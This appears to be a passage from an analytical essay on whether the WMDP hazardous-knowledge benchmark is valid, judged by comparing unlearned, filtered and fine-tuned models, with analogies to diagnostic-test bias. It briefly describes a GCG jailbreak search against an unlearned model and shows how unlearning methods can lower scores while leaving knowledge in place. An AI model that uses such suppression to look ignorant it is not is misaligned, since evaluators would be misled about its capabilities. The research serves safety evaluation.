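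In the realistic scenario, the extra accuracy comes from errors that the protein test and the composite share. Of 4,500 patients without the disease, 1,350 test positive for the protein, and the composite also wrongly classifies 400 of these as diseased. The study therefore counts those 400 as correct results for the protein test and only the remaining 950 as errors. Kohn and colleagues give the general rule that a test looks better than it is when it and its standard tend to err on the same patients, and worse than it is when they err independently. An unlearned model that retains its biology knowledge but cannot handle multiple choice leads to a shared error of this kind, because the benchmark underestimates the model's knowledge and the label derived from the benchmark repeats the error.

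An independent standard can also mislead if investigators apply it selectively. Karch and colleagues assumed that autopsies are more common when the protein test and the composite disagree, so 54% of the false positives were autopsied but only 21% of the true negatives. When they judged the protein test only on autopsied patients, its specificity in the same scenario came out more than 20 points too low. A laboratory that asked experts to question only the models with surprising scores would have the same problem.

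In discrepant analysis, a laboratory runs a new test and an established one on every specimen, and sends only the disagreements for a third, confirmatory test. The reason for rechecking, as *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) explains, is that the new test may be more sensitive than the established one, and many of its apparent false positives may be infections that the older test missed. But rechecking can only turn disagreements into agreements, because the laboratory never rechecks a specimen that both tests got wrong.

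Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have an infection, that the old and new tests each detect 80% of infections independently, and that the old test never gives a false positive. Together the tests find 96 infections and miss 4. The laboratory does not retest those 4 people, so it counts them as healthy even if its confirmatory test is perfect. It therefore calculates the new test's sensitivity as 80 out of 96, or 83.3%, instead of the true 80%.

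*Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* reports an evaluation of a laboratory's own DNA test for chlamydia. After the researchers resolved the disagreements between this test and the established one, its specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6%, its sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5%, and the share of its positive results that counted as correct from 71.0% to 84.3%. Some of this improvement may be genuine, because the recheck probably corrected errors in the established test, so the 5-point rise in specificity does not measure bias alone. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias is usually upward. In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu objects on principle to giving a new test any part in determining who has the disease, and rejects the claim that the method's estimates of specificity have little bias.

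Shared errors are especially troublesome when researchers compare two tests. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect standard strongly distorted the difference in accuracy between two tests only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's and the other's were not. The same situation arises when researchers compare how well two hazard benchmarks separate "unlearned" models from untreated ones, if they used one of those benchmarks to label the models. That benchmark will look better even if the other measures knowledge better.

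### How far the comparison with patients goes

The medical figures cannot be used to estimate the inflation for AI models. The protein test was one part of a diagnosis that also depended on dementia and other symptoms, so the diagnosis could differ from the test result. A label based only on the benchmark's score always matches the benchmark, so the inflation would be the difference between 100% and the benchmark's true accuracy.

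AI researchers can copy a model exactly and question it thousands of times without fatigue affecting the answers, which doctors cannot do with patients. They can therefore easily remove selection on noise by writing more questions after the selection is over. However, they have no equivalent of an autopsy to settle what knowledge a model contains.

The more serious difference is that models are few and closely related. Karch and colleagues could simulate thousands of separate patients. The forty models in the example all descend from one, and even models from different companies often have similar designs and overlapping training text. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the error of treating related observations as independent, such as counting repeated measurements from one animal as separate cases. Lazic found this error in 12% of the papers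 in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the cost. If the scores of n models have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With forty models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is just under two. Running the same unlearning method on the same model another hundred times would hardly change it. If the method damages multiple-choice answering in that model, all the runs may share the damage, and a researcher could mistake their agreement for repeated confirmation. Models with different origins, altered by different methods, would provide a better check, though few laboratories have many of them.

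## Unlearned models as evidence for the WMDP benchmark

The main published argument that uses unlearned models to support the validity of a hazard benchmark is in the 2024 paper on WMDP by Li and colleagues. It appears in the version with 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them on biology. The argument is based on tests of two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after unlearning.

### The argument in the 2024 paper

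Li and colleagues intended WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to serve as a target for unlearning methods. Because they define successful unlearning by WMDP accuracy, a low score counts as the removal of hazardous knowledge.

They designed their unlearning method, CUT, to give a model a beginner's grasp of chosen topics. For each topic, they gave the original model one sentence telling it that it was a novice and another telling it that it was an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gave a vector h. They then trained the model so that its activations on a hazardous text x would move from their usual values, M(x), to

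M(x) + c · h

with c set at 50. For biology, the topics were the benchmark's own categories, and the hazardous texts included the papers behind its questions.

Scores on WMDP's biology questions fell as intended, from 65.5% to 29.3% for Zephyr-7B and from 76.3% to 30.9% for Yi-34B, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues needed other evidence to show that the models had lost the knowledge and that WMDP was a good measure of it. They offered several checks, the most important of which used questions they had kept out of the published benchmark.

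### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from WMDP as too sensitive and used them as a private test. If the published questions are a good proxy for material too dangerous to publish, a model's accuracy on the two sets should rise and fall together. They tested both models before and after CUT, found similar accuracy on the two sets each time, and concluded that WMDP was a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

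This check could have failed, because the models would have kept their high scores on the private questions if CUT had erased only the facts in the published ones. The people who judged the 122 questions too sensitive also based that judgment on content, without looking at how any model had answered. The result therefore supports a limited claim, that in these two models accuracy on the milder questions predicts accuracy on the more sensitive ones.

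However, the private test is much less independent than it may appear. Its 122 questions were part of WMDP until they were removed, so they share its writing process, threat models and four-option format. Li and colleagues do not state whether the forget set also contained the papers the questions were based on, but the vectors that steered CUT covered whole categories of dangerous biology. If CUT damaged a model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions on those subjects, it would have lowered both scores.

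The same is true of the treated models. Li and colleagues use the result to support the benchmark, and in their conclusion they also cite it as evidence that CUT "successfully removes hazardous knowledge from a private sensitive dataset". The result supports the benchmark only if CUT removed the knowledge, but citing it as evidence of that removal assumes that the questions measure the knowledge.

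There are also only four pairs of scores, from two models in two conditions, and their correlation depends largely on the gap between treated and untreated models. Suppose both models scored 65% on a private test before CUT and 30% after it. The private scores would still have a correlation of 0.98 with the four WMDP scores, even though they showed no difference between the two models. With 122 questions, each private score also has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so two "similar" accuracies could differ by several points.

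A stronger version of this check would use models that had not undergone unlearning, so researchers would not have to assume that any unlearning method had worked. They could give the WMDP and private questions to several dozen of these models and see whether the scores agree. General capability would raise scores on both sets, so the researchers would also need a comparison exam, such as college biology. If WMDP scores predicted the private scores better than the comparison exam did, WMDP would be the better proxy.

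Even a perfect result would not show that answering sensitive questions leads to actual harm. Li and colleagues write that this experiment demonstrates that models with lower WMDP scores are "less capable for malicious use", but it measured only accuracy on more multiple-choice questions, and nobody tried to use the models for anything resembling an attack.

### Looking for the knowledge inside the model

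An unlearned model might still work out the right answer and then refuse to give it. Li and colleagues looked for hidden answers of this kind with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts which of the four letters is correct. For activations a, it computes a score for each letter k,

score(k) = w(k) · a + b(k)

and picks the letter with the highest score. The researchers trained the weights w and b on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested the probe on the other half, at every layer of both treated models. The probe did only slightly better than guessing. They took this to suggest that CUT had not merely hidden the information.

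The probe is evidence against one alternative explanation, that the treated models worked out the answers and suppressed them only at the last step. If they had, a probe of the earlier layers should have found the answers. Because the questions were split into halves, the probe also could not succeed by memorising the answers it was tested on. But both halves are WMDP questions, so a check on one half is no more independent of the benchmark than the original score.

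A failed probe also does not show that CUT removed the knowledge. A probe can find an answer only if the model computes one while processing the question. By shifting the activations, CUT may disrupt that processing, so that no layer holds an answer even if the facts are still stored in the weights. This is plausible because CUT changes the weights in only three neighbouring layers. A probe can also fail because it has too little training data. There are only about 760 biology questions, and each layer produces thousands of activation values, so a failure means little unless the same probe succeeds on the untreated model.

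Li and colleagues also attacked Yi-34B with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to make a model answer a question it would normally refuse. They took one biology and one cybersecurity question from WMDP, reworded them and removed the answer options. The search succeeded against the untreated model within 50 steps. The treated model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computation. Li and colleagues read this as a sign of robustness.

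CUT's stated aim was a novice's level of knowledge, but a novice asked about virology gives a vague or mistaken answer in ordinary sentences. A model that produces gibberish may have lost the ability to process the subject at all. This is only a hint, because the evidence comes from two questions and the attack itself adds nonsense to the prompt.

### Damage to ordinary virology

The scores on MMLU, a general academic exam, are better evidence of what CUT removed. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B and the share of its above-chance score that each model lost, calculated as (before − after) / (before − 25).

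| Test | Zephyr-7B, before and after | Share lost | Yi-34B, before and after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5%, 29.3% | 89% | 76.3%, 30.9% | 88% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4%, 22.9% | all | 56.6%, 27.7% | 91% |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3%, 64.6% | 2% | 88.2%, 81.9% | 10% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9%, 24.9% | all | 45.8%, 29.2% | 80% |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0%, 50.0% | 34% | 84.0%, 46.0% | 64% |
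| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 44.2%, 40.5% | 19% | 54.4%, 50.2% | 14% |

CUT was fairly selective. Zephyr-7B did almost as well on college biology after CUT as before, so it could still answer biology questions and multiple-choice questions in general. Both models also kept most of their chemistry score, which Li and colleagues had not tried to lower.

However, both models lost at least as large a share of their score on MMLU's virology section, which tests the subject as a student might learn it, as on WMDP's biology questions. Zephyr-7B's 22.9% is two points below chance, but luck could easily explain that gap on such a short section, and the treated model was probably guessing. Yi-34B's score on ordinary computer security also fell by 38 points, more than twice its fall on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that CUT "unlearns too much".

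This imprecision is a more serious problem for validating WMDP than for unlearning, where better methods might fix it. The treated and untreated models differ in their grasp of virology as a whole, so any test that requires knowledge of virology would separate them, whether or not its questions are dangerous. MMLU's virology section, which is not a hazard benchmark, separated them about as well as WMDP did.

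In an appendix to the paper, Li and colleagues ran something close to a placebo test. They applied CUT to physics, law and economics, using openly licensed textbooks as the forget sets and MMLU questions as the tests. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 38.8% to 22.2% on physics, from 56.7% to 22.9% on law and from 60.2% to 29% on economics. Unlearning law also lowered accuracy on the neighbouring subject of jurisprudence, from 71.3% to 32.4%. CUT can evidently lower scores in whatever subject an engineer chooses. A fall after unlearning is therefore some evidence that the test covers the chosen subject, but not that the subject is hazardous.

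The next table compares several explanations of the low WMDP biology scores with the checks described so far. Every row except the last contains predictions.

| What CUT did to the model | Withheld questions | Linear probe | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased only the facts in the published questions | stays high | near chance | little change |
| Erased hazardous biology and spared the rest of virology | falls | near chance | little change |
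| Erased virology in general | falls | near chance | falls |
| Left the knowledge in place, but the model hides its answers | falls | well above chance | falls |
| Left the knowledge in place, but the model cannot process text about viruses | falls | near chance | falls |
| *Observed* | *falls* | *slightly above chance* | *falls* |

Two explanations fit all the observations. The models may have lost their knowledge of virology in general, or they may still have it but be unable to use it when a question mentions viruses. They belong in the low-knowledge group only if the first explanation is correct, and in that case the group lacks knowledge of virology as a whole. WMDP would be best supported as a measure of specifically hazardous knowledge if the models had lost only the dangerous part of virology, but that explanation fits the virology scores badly.

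### Grounds that do not depend on unlearning

Treating the unlearned models as the main support for WMDP would be unfair, because the writing and checking of its questions did not depend on CUT, the unlearning method. Li and colleagues began with threat models, which are written accounts of how someone might carry out an attack and where a language model could help. For biology, they followed a chain from choosing an agent through designing, building and testing it, and wrote questions for the parts they thought safe to publish. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality.

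This is evidence about the test's content, independent of any score. It is weaker evidence about hazard, partly because some of the material, such as that on ways of acquiring pathogens, consists mainly of things an unskilled person could find through routine online searches, as Li and colleagues note. A model that can answer questions about such material may add little to what a search engine already provides.

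*The WMDP Benchmark* cautions that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps of an attack. The paper treats a low score as stronger evidence, saying that it probably means the model lacks the knowledge needed to help. That inference is reasonable for an ordinary model, which can be expected to do well on questions it understands. It is much less reliable for a model that engineers have altered to lower its score.

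Li and colleagues did not use the benchmark questions themselves for unlearning, and they warn that benchmarking only on WMDP "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". They suggest that tests based on open-ended conversation may be more promising for future models. Many later users of the benchmark took little notice of these caveats.

### Low scores without lost knowledge

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024, drawn from a public online list, to see how researchers were using WMDP and similar benchmarks. TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for 31% of the papers. Four papers evaluated unlearning only on WMDP, despite the warning against doing so. Thaker, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not represent the whole field, but it shows how heavily researchers had come to rely on a few benchmarks.

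In their most revealing experiment, they took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes Covid-19 and a term that often appears in WMDP's unlearning texts. This should have made no difference, because the correct answer was still there and they had removed questions containing "not" or "except", where the new option might have been right. The untreated Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better than before, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out as the answer to an unrelated question.

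The version of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU, CUT's successor, did far worse, with accuracy dropping by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% across MMLU, to near chance level. When the researchers added a second technique meant to make the unlearning more robust, accuracy fell below chance in every category they tested. The treated model had answered many of these questions correctly when the virus was not among the options, so it still had the knowledge they required, but one term in a wrong answer stopped it from using that knowledge.

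WMDP's biology questions contain many terms associated with viruses. If one such term can disrupt a model's answer to an unrelated question, these terms may account for much of the low WMDP score. A low score from a model treated in this way is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge. The experiment does not show that the model retains its knowledge of virology, however, since a model could lose that knowledge and also be disrupted by the term.

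Thaker and colleagues also looked at ECO, an unlearning method that leaves the model's weights alone. ECO uses a classifier to detect queries about a forbidden subject and corrupts them before they reach the model. The developers trained the first version's WMDP classifier on the test questions, which the testing software introduces with a line naming the topic. That line contained the word "college" for many of the MMLU questions but none of the WMDP questions, and the classifier had learned to tell them apart by that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random.

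They then trained a filter on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions. On the other half, it lowered accuracy in WMDP biology from 63.7% to 31.7%, almost the same as the 31.2% they quote for RMU. Accuracy in MMLU virology stayed at 49.4%, compared with 25.9% for RMU. The filter was less effective on cybersecurity, where it lowered accuracy only to 39.8%. Thaker and colleagues report these results with caution, because the filter needs access to questions of the same kind as the test.

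The filter is a clear counterexample to the validation of WMDP. Its biology score would put the filtered system in the low group with RMU's model, even though the underlying model keeps all its knowledge. A filter can still be a sensible safeguard for a company that controls all access to its model, but the filtered system is not an example of a model without hazardous knowledge.

Thaker and colleagues conclude that there is no guarantee that scores on these benchmarks even correlate with unlearning. They grant that WMDP's unlearning texts are distinct from its test questions. This is true in that the texts contain no test items, but many of the biology questions came from those same papers. They recommend that benchmark designers add several question formats and hold some back, and that researchers reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data. They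 would call suppressing a general topic, such as bioweapons, "censorship" or "alignment". This change would help here because readers are less likely to assume that a "censored" model lacks the knowledge.

They criticize the use of these benchmarks to judge unlearning methods, and their results leave open how well WMDP measures the knowledge of ordinary models. The benchmark may measure that knowledge accurately even if unlearning can lower a model's score without removing what it knows. The criticism undermines the argument from unlearned models, because that argument requires the unlearned models to lack the knowledge being tested.

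### Scoring methods by WMDP accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later work still uses WMDP accuracy to measure forgetting. Batorski and Swoboda go furthest with EvoMU, the system that searches automatically for unlearning formulas. According to their appendix, the forget set for the WMDP experiments is the multiple-choice questions in WMDP's biology section. They measure forgetting as the drop in accuracy on that section and mention no separate questions for the final test.

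The formula that their search selected for WMDP shows what this involves. Leaving out the averaging over examples, it is

L = 1.5 · [log p(y_f) − log p₀(y_f)] − [log p(y_r) − log p₀(y_r)]

where p is the probability that the model under training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability from the original model, y_f is the answer to a forget question and y_r is the answer to a question whose subject the model should retain. Training minimises L, which makes the forget answers less probable. Since the forget questions are WMDP questions, the training directly lowers the probability of the correct answers on which Batorski and Swoboda then test the model. Li and colleagues had tried to avoid this by keeping the questions out of unlearning.

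In the experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, fell from 73% to 25% on WMDP biology and from 65% to 53% on MMLU. The best earlier method in the comparison reached the same WMDP score but lowered the MMLU score to 44%. Batorski and Swoboda describe WMDP's target as "a transferable capability", and training on the questions may have removed something broader than the ability to answer them. The WMDP score cannot show whether it did, because a model that had learned only to avoid the right answers to these questions would score just as low.

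EvoMU reports forgetting as 1 minus accuracy and treats larger values as stronger suppression. A model that got every question wrong would therefore receive a perfect score of 1, even though it would have to know the right answers to avoid them every time. EvoMU's result of 0.75 is exactly what guessing would produce, so this did not happen in its experiment, but the measure does not penalize it.

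*Unlearners Can Lie* avoids that mistake by treating accuracy close to 25% as the sign of effective forgetting. It mainly examines whether a model honestly admits that it no longer knows something, which a low score alone does not show. The researchers added a fifth option, "I don't know", to questions about the forgotten subject, and models produced by some methods chose it very often. To find out why, the researchers replaced the text of that option with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, and then shuffled the position of the options. For methods that reduce the probability of the forgotten answers, the rate of choosing the added option dropped towards chance once its position varied.

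These models had been choosing answers by their position. This is direct evidence that unlearning can change how a model takes a multiple-choice test, apart from any change in what it knows. *Unlearners Can Lie* relies on the same models' WMDP scores to decide which methods forget effectively, but those scores also come from multiple-choice questions, so there is reason to be cautious about them. The questions themselves are another reason for caution, because models can sometimes guess the right option on WMDP from its length.

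Other measures of forgetting can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* observes that earlier studies rarely examined whether their measures were valid, and gives examples from TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. In one, the original model answered that an author typically wrote her books in English to reach a global audience, and the unlearned model answered that she mainly wrote in English. The score for overlap with the original answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, and the probability of that exact answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, although the model had plainly kept the fact. A reader can see this failure because the answer is a sentence, but a WMDP answer is a single letter, and a wrong letter doesn't show whether the model has forgotten the fact.

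These later papers use WMDP accuracy to compare unlearning methods, whereas Li and colleagues inferred from their withheld questions that WMDP is valid. Citing the number of published methods that lower WMDP scores as evidence for the benchmark would be circular. Developers keep the methods that lower the score and discard the rest, so that number would grow whether or not a low score means that a model has forgotten anything.

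## Groups defined by what a model was trained on

Data filtering lets researchers define groups of models without looking at their scores. The training record, which lists the data used to train a model and the data left out, shows which models were not trained on the removed texts. Anyone with the record can therefore assign the groups before running any model on the test.

A training record, however, shows only which texts a model was trained on, and the model may learn little from a text that appeared once in its training data. It may also learn a fact from another text that the developer overlooked. Researchers can best control both problems by making up the facts themselves.

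### Invented authors

TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors, has 200 author profiles with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers fine-tune a model on these profiles. A model without this fine-tuning can only guess the authors' birth dates. In an example from *SHRED*, a model trained on all the authors correctly answered that Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951. A second model, trained on nine tenths of the authors but not Majumdar, answered just as fluently that he was born on August 12, 1971.

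Researchers know that the second model has no information about Majumdar, so it is a useful standard for models that have supposedly unlearned him. In one experiment, *SHRED* trained several unlearned models on 40 of the 400 question-and-answer pairs they were supposed to have forgotten, then measured how far the probability of a correct answer rose across the forgotten material. The average rise was 0.05 for a model with no earlier training on these authors and 0.67 for a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues developed. The 40 pairs taught the model with no earlier training almost nothing about the other authors, so they are unlikely to have taught the RMU model much either. Most of the knowledge the RMU model seemed to relearn had probably survived the unlearning.

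### Sixty models with known histories

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used TOFU to test measures of unlearning. They took 400 questions about 20 authors as the target facts and trained 60 copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small openly available model.

Thirty copies learned the target facts, ten from the original questions and answers, ten from paraphrased answers, and ten from long biographies based on the same facts. The other thirty learned about the remaining 180 authors. Ten of them were trained on nothing else, ten were also trained on the target questions with wrong answers, and ten were also trained on biographies of celebrities. For each set of ten, Dorna and colleagues used five learning rates, which control how much each training step changes a model, and saved a copy at two points in each training run.

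The wrong answers and celebrity biographies were a sensible precaution, because without them a measure might have separated the groups just by detecting which models had been trained on a certain kind of text. Dorna and colleagues also reworded the test questions, because TOFU normally reuses the questions from training and a model could do well by recognising them.

They then applied 12 measures to all 60 models and calculated an AUC for each measure. ROUGE, which counts the words that a model's answer shares with the correct one, had an AUC of 0.79. Of the 900 possible pairs of one model that learned the facts and one that did not, ROUGE scored the first higher in about 710. The two answers about Majumdar suggest why it did no better. Each is eight words long, counting the day and year, and the first five words are identical, so a model that had not learned the facts would get more than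 half marks for repeating the wording of the question.

The best measure, with an AUC of 0.95, was the Truth Ratio,

p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong)]

where p(correct) is the probability that the model gives to a paraphrase of the right answer and p(wrong) is the probability it gives to a similar but false one. The worst measure, at 0.71, was p(correct) alone. A model may give a sentence a low probability because the wording is unusual, even if it knows the fact. Comparing the sentence with a false one of the same form removes much of this effect, which probably explains why the ratio works so much better than one of its own ingredients. The choice of ignorant models may also have helped, since ten of the thirty had learned wrong answers to the target questions and so had a reason to prefer false statements.

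Nobody chose these models by their scores, so any of the measures could have done badly in the comparison. The usual formula gives ROUGE's AUC a standard error of about 0.06, so its true value could plausibly lie between 0.67 and 0.91. That range is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes 60 independent models, but these all started from the same model and each training run supplied two. The gap between 0.71 and 0.95 is probably real, but the order of the measures in between could easily change.

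Dorna and colleagues also checked whether a low score stayed low when they stored an unlearned model's weights less precisely, and whether the model relearned the facts faster than a model that had never known them. Extraction Strength, which is based on how much of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest, did best across all the checks. Truth Ratio came third. These further checks are useful only alongside the comparison of known groups, because a measure that gave every model the same score would be stable but detect nothing.

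### The same check on models that read images

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, applied the method to models that handle both images and text. Starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B, they trained one group of models on the target knowledge and a matched group without it. They used MLLMU, a privacy benchmark whose knowledge researchers add to models by fine-tuning. The table compares some of the AUCs from the two studies.

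| Measure | What it is based on | Dorna and colleagues, text only | Chen and colleagues, images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | Probability of a right answer compared with a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Min-K% | Probability of the least expected words in a text | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Probability | Probability of the exact answer | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Min-K%++ | A variant of Min-K% | 0.81 | 0.59 |
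| ROUGE | Words shared with the correct answer | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The ranking of the measures changed considerably. Truth Ratio was the best of the twelve for the text models but ranked near the middle for the others, and Min-K%++ fell to last place, with a score not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. A measure that passes on one kind of model and one kind of fact therefore needs to be checked again on another.

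The best measure in Chen and colleagues' study, at 0.991, was the KS-Test, which statistically compares a model's Truth Ratios with those of a reference model that never learned the target facts. This gives it an advantage, because the reference model is itself an example of the group the measure has to identify. The test would also be hard to apply to hazardous knowledge from the web, because researchers seldom have a reference model that never learned it.

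WMDP marks each answer right or wrong, and the most similar measures separated the groups poorly. The AUC was 0.63 for accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions and 0.60 for classification questions. Both measures were very stable under the further checks, so a researcher who looked only at stability would have recommended them. WMDP's questions are different, and its accuracy may separate groups much better, but these results are a reason to test whether it does.

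Both studies support the claim that some measures detect facts that researchers have taught a model. Neither provides evidence about hazard, because the facts are harmless ones, such as a fictional author's birthday. The claim about detection may also not hold for virology, because the TOFU facts came from a small set of texts that the researchers controlled completely, while a model learns virology from a huge number of web pages and papers and can infer some facts from others. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks they used may not reflect how models learn and forget in realistic conditions.

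### Exposure without learning

The Hubble models used in the *SHRED* experiments show that exposure does not always leave a measurable trace. Researchers trained these 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, one with a set of inserted documents and another without. The test gave each model the start of an inserted document and scored how closely its continuation matched the original, from 0 to 1.

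On documents about facts from a database, the model trained on them scored 1.00 and the other model scored 0.12. On literary passages, the scores were 0.20 and 0.17. The training records distinguish the two models equally well in both cases, but the scores on literary passages barely do.

The trained model may not have memorised the literary passages, or it may have learned things from them that this test could not detect. A researcher with only the second pair of scores could not tell which. Training records make it possible for a test to fail, but if it does, researchers still have to find out whether the high group had learned anything.

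### Biology removed before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in this literature to a training-record check on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of texts and some on a filtered one. The models all had the same design, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Other documents replaced the ones the filter removed, so the filtered models had no less training overall. The researchers wanted a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download and were not trying to validate WMDP, but their models form the kind of groups that a validation needs.

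They first had a language model read papers in WMDP's biology forget set and list technical terms that seldom occur in ordinary text. After a second check, and after removing terms that were also common in general biology papers, they had 6,178 terms. The "strong" filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed documents with at least two terms to a classifier trained to tell forget-set papers from other texts, and removed only those that the classifier also flagged. This reduced the share removed in the final stage to about 5%.

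The word list was deliberately broad, with terms such as "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine". In one test, it flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. The filtering therefore removed a good deal of ordinary medicine from the models' training data, along with the material on biological threats.

The filtered models seem to have lost little else. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on the general exam MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered one. However, O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology separately, using only MMLU's high-school and college biology sections. They left out virology because it overlaps with WMDP's topics. The virology section had revealed how much ordinary knowledge CUT damaged, and without it these results cannot show whether the filter removed only hazardous virology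 or virology as a whole.

### A filter made from the test's own sources

In this experiment, a model belongs to the low group because engineers removed documents from its training data. Its group was set before it was tested, so the comparison avoids the most obvious kind of circularity. If WMDP measured only a model's ability to read long sentences, the filtered and unfiltered models would probably have scored about the same.

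The groups still depend on the test's sources. The forget set includes the papers Li and colleagues used to write WMDP's biology questions, and the filter's word list and classifier both came from that set. O'Brien and colleagues then measured the filter's success mainly with WMDP. The filter may therefore have been especially good at removing material on topics WMDP covers, and worse at removing other hazardous biology. An outside researcher cannot easily correct for this by excluding the source papers, because Li and colleagues did not publish which question came from which paper.

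WMDP scores also influenced the training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the biology questions, and they included more scientific text in the final stage partly to raise that score. This does not sort the models by score, because the filtered models had the same amount of training. It did ensure that the unfiltered model scored high enough for filtering to make a visible difference. The comparison would have been useless if that model had been guessing.

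### Questions that models can answer without reading them

Before comparing the models, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% on WMDP's biology section. That is 21 points above chance and only about 7 points below the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove this problem by giving three other models the answer options without the questions. Each model chose the correct option between 50% and 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20. They set these 405 aside as "shortcut" questions and kept the other 868 as a cleaner test. Because they used other models to choose the questions, they did not select the ones that best separated filtered from unfiltered models.

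| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the cleaner test, filtering lowered the score by about 9 points, roughly half the distance between the unfiltered model's score and chance. This is decent evidence that the questions test biological knowledge, because models did worse on them when biology texts were removed from the training data.

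The strong filter lowered the score on the 405 shortcut questions by 24 points, far more than on the remaining 868. If models could answer the shortcut questions purely from length or style, removing biology texts should have made little difference. A model that knows biology may be able to pick out the only true statement among four options without seeing the question. Discarding the 405 questions therefore probably left a set with fewer tricks, but it may also have removed some fair measures of knowledge.

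O'Brien and colleagues made a second set by changing the format. In a cloze test, the model sees only the question, and researchers calculate how probable it finds each of the four answers. A long answer naturally has a lower probability than a short one, so they used the average over its n tokens,

score(answer) = (1/n) · Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

and counted the answer with the highest score as the model's choice. They removed 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers, and kept 1,076.

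This format is harder because the models cannot see the answer options. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on it, and the filtered models scored at about chance level. The filtered models' score of about 34% in multiple choice may come partly from comparing the options, since they no longer beat chance when the options were hidden. Researchers could find this fault in the multiple-choice test because they had a separate reason to expect these models to know little.

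The format also affects whether one ordinary model appears to have more hazardous knowledge than another. Google's Gemma-3 4B beat O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model by 9 points on the 868 multiple-choice questions, but the two were level on the cloze test.

### Ignorant models and suppressed ones

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied to a finished model. Like RMU, circuit breaking disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. They also tested a version with additional training to resist attempts to restore the hazardous knowledge.

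Which method looked better depended on the test format. The circuit-broken models scored lower than the filtered ones on the 868 multiple-choice questions, but the filtered models scored slightly lower on the cloze test. Grouping the models by multiple-choice score alone would have put the circuit-broken models further into the low-knowledge group than the filtered ones.

O'Brien and colleagues trained both the circuit-broken and the filtered models further on Wikipedia text that had no particular connection with biology. The circuit-broken models' scores quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught one set of models the answers without teaching the other, so the circuit-broken models must have had most of the knowledge already. The filtered models serve the same purpose for biology as the retrained models do for TOFU, which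 is to show how a model behaves when it has not learned something.

Another experiment showed that the filtered models could still read about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, then tested the models on them with and without the relevant summary. Filtered models did well when given the summary, but circuit-broken models often failed even though it contained the answer. Li and colleagues' results had left open whether unlearned models had lost their knowledge of viruses or had become unable to process text about them. This experiment shows that, for circuit breaking, at least part of the low score comes from trouble processing the text. The filtered models are a much better low group because they did not have this problem.

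The filter might also have removed exam questions from the training data, leaving the models with less practice at multiple choice. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their word list flagged. Both models improved by about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points. Lack of practice is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

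These checks make the groups more convincing but not independent of WMDP's sources. The 1,000 new questions came from papers in the same forget set, so they are at least as closely connected to the filter as the original questions are.

### How much of the test the forget set covers

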